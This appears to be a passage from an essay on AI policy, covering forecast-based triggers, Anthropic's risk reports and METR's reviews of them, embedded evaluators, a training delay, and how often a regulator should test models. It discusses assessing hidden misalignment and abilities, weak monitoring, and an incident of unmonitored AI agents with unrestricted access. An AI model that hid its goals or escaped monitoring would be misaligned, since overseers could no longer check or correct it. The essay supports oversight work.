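| Decision | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Support for research and training | Continuously | These take years to pay off, and stopping and starting is expensive |
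| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or falling wages appear in the data | Officials can measure the effects, but have to set up the schemes beforehand |

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, but warn against letting indicators set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and scored high on benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to set in advance, and people argue about what it means once a model crosses it.

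A government can follow both pieces of advice by having a trigger start a review instead of a fixed response. But officials could hold the review and then do nothing. To make that harder, the government could name the officials responsible, give them two weeks to decide and require them to publish their reasons.

Sarma and colleagues also explain why decision-makers often ignore forecasts. A minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters can help by estimating the probability with and without the policy. The regulator made this comparison when it calculated that better tests would lower the chance of missing a dangerous model from 14% to 10%.

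Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI before 2030. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if these leaders are right, many of the preparations the researchers recommend won't be ready in time. Governments should therefore begin with the preparations they can complete quickly.

### Developers judging their own risks

AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models, but they would also lose the most if a model were found too dangerous to use. Anthropic's series of risk reports, which METR reviewed, is the best public example of a company assessing its own models under this conflict of interest.

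Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could cause a catastrophe. It breaks the argument into claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that shows up in most situations, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

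*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

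Why the risk is low matters, even though Anthropic and METR both concluded that it is. If safeguards keep it low, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models can't do enough damage, every improvement weakens the conclusion. Anthropic's report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review three months later. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown about 1.7-fold by then.

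The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it didn't remove anything. The internal version included examples that the public couldn't see, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

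METR's reviews of a different section, on AI systems automating research, show how hard it can be to apply a threshold. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR later published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

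By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research, and according to ai.rud.is its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An if-then commitment is of little use if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. A company that judges this for itself can interpret unclear evidence in its own favor. It could instead promise to act as soon as an outside reviewer finds it plausible that a model has crossed the threshold. The company would sometimes take precautions too early, but an early warning threshold is meant to allow for that.

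Anthropic's reports do contain admissions that a company trying only to look good would have left out. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another incident, in which AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. These disclosures count in favour of self-assessment. But Anthropic didn't notice the gap in its filters sooner, and an annual examination could have missed it for just as long.

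### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and an auditor. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR as an auditor. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

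METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning more than once, which is some evidence against the first objection. The second objection is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research showed. Redaction can be reasonable, but a government official with the power to act should be able to read the full version.

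### Decision-makers who don't understand the analysis

A sound analysis is little use to someone who approves it without following the argument. Engineers have traditionally taken a good safety case as evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is becoming unsafe, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI systems can produce coherent documents that nobody has properly thought through.

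Under one proposal, a decision-maker would write a statement explaining why they understand enough to decide. It would describe the decision and how they have framed it, the system and where it will be used, and the argument that the system is safe. It would also list what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters. Others would then test whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

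An examiner could check whether the head of the regulator understands the fault tree by asking what would happen if the developer and an outside group used the same flawed test. The correct answer is that the outside group would no longer protect against that flaw, but someone who had read only the summary might say that two tests are safer than one.

Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to know which simplifications an analysis makes and whether they are "true enough" for the decision. The regulator's estimate was 14% when it treated every year alike and 18% when it didn't. The simplification is good enough for choosing a safeguard, because better tests come out ahead either way, but not for enforcing a limit of 15%, because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

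The researchers tried the method on two cases, one involving a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Working through it led them to change the system and the decision as well as the safety argument, which is encouraging. They devised tests of understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so we don't know whether real officials would pass, or whether those who passed would make better decisions.

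### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

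In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project then estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5–7% of six weeks.

The effect is probably so small because research continues when a training run stops. If Anthropic's researchers keep finding better algorithms in December, the run that starts in January will be more efficient than the one they postponed, and the company will recover much of the lost time. To slow capabilities substantially, a developer would also have to slow the research.

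Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts like this one, which estimate what a particular decision would change. The estimated difference between two dates can be more reliable than either date, since an error that moves both by a year may hardly affect the difference. But it still depends on assumptions about how compute and research combine, which are among the least certain parts of the AI Futures Project's work.

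The estimate also doesn't show that the delay was pointless, because Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. The delay is better judged by what Anthropic achieves during those six weeks. If it fixes a weakness that would have let someone steal the next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing a list of planned fixes and later reporting what it had done.

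### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The industry then used it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore came to see it as more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

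A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can encourage either caution or a race. Suppose two companies read that one of them could automate AI research next year. Each might prefer that both slow down, but if neither trusts the other, each has a reason to hurry. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. Anthropic has also said that "you can't do safety from second place", a comment Amodei agrees the company could have handled better. The argument may be sincere and even correct, but it gives every company that accepts it a reason to keep up with the fastest.

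It is hard to measure how much forecasts contribute to competition between companies, since nobody can observe the same year without the forecasts. Companies had strong commercial reasons to compete anyway. Keeping forecasts secret would give governments and the public less time to prepare, while the companies would still have their own projections.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by describing what would happen under different choices. A forecast that a capability will arrive in 2027 "unless developers slow down" at least shows readers that they have a choice. But it is harder to score, because if developers do slow down, perhaps after reading the forecast, nobody will know whether it was right. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, since a company that forecasts rapid progress may be trying to attract investors.

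### False alarms and missed dangers

Many people argue that governments should prepare for AI capabilities to arrive early, because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse for a government than building the means to test for it before they are needed.

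But they warn that the argument, taken far enough, can justify almost any precaution. Bad rules can favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, or restrict AI tools that defenders need. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. Repeated false alarms may also make people ignore the next warning.

A simple calculation can show when a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose the regulator can restrict a developer's models during an emergency examination. This costs *C* whether or not the models are dangerous. If they are, it prevents an expected loss of *L*. The regulator should restrict them if the probability of danger, *p*, is high enough that:

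*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose *C* is $20 million. The regulator's estimate that a dangerous model is in use without its knowledge is 14% before a spot check, 32% after a positive result and about 10% after a clean one. The right decision depends on the expected loss:

| Expected loss if the models are dangerous | Restrict if the probability is above | Before the check (14%) | After a positive result (32%) | After a clean result (10%) |
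|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |
| $100 million | 20% | Don't restrict | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| $1 billion | 2% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The spot check could change the decision only in the middle row. With an expected loss of $1 billion, the regulator should act without waiting for the result, because even a clean one wouldn't change its decision. People who call for more evidence before acting should be able to describe a result that would change the decision.

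The formula reduces risk to probability times consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick warned against, and it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss. As Sarma and colleagues note, a government official and an investor can accept the same forecast and still make different decisions because they weigh security against innovation differently. They can use the calculation to find where they disagree, but they still have to settle the disagreement politically.

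### A revised testing schedule

The regulator can now replace its annual test. Suppose it decides that the time horizon of leading models should no more than double between tests. It then has to test every seven months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or every four if it doubles every four. The table shows what happens if it chooses the wrong interval:

| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
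|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 4 months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |

If the regulator tests every four months and progress is slow, it runs one or two unnecessary tests per developer each year. If it tests every seven months and progress is fast, models improve 3.4-fold between tests. Unless tests are very expensive, four months is the better choice, especially since recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

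If the examination itself takes two months, each result is two months old when the regulator receives it and six months old when the next one arrives. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon will have grown 2.8-fold by then. To keep its latest result within a factor of two of the current horizon, the regulator would have to start a new examination every two months, or shorten each one to two weeks and start one every three and a half months.

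Some companies have promised to test more than once a year. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's older policy full marks for scheduling tests by both elapsed time and growth in compute. The Korean company Naver promised to test every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. If "performance" meant the time horizon, a sixfold increase would take at least ten months even on the faster trend, so the three-month limit would come first. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for how often they promised to test.

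The regulator could also test a model whenever its developer reports a major change to the model or its access to tools, or when the model scores well above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a trigger will sometimes go off by chance, but a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary test, so an automatic trigger makes more sense for a test than for a ban.

The regulator should test at least every four months, and sooner if an indicator appears. Indicators can't replace the schedule, because a developer that hides a model won't trigger any of them. Legislators should avoid writing "four months" into the law, since the trend may change before they can amend the law. They could instead require the regulator to test often enough that leading models' capabilities no more than double between tests, and let it choose the measure and the interval. METR's current tasks can no longer measure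 the best models reliably, so the regulator will need a better measure to tell whether it is meeting that requirement.
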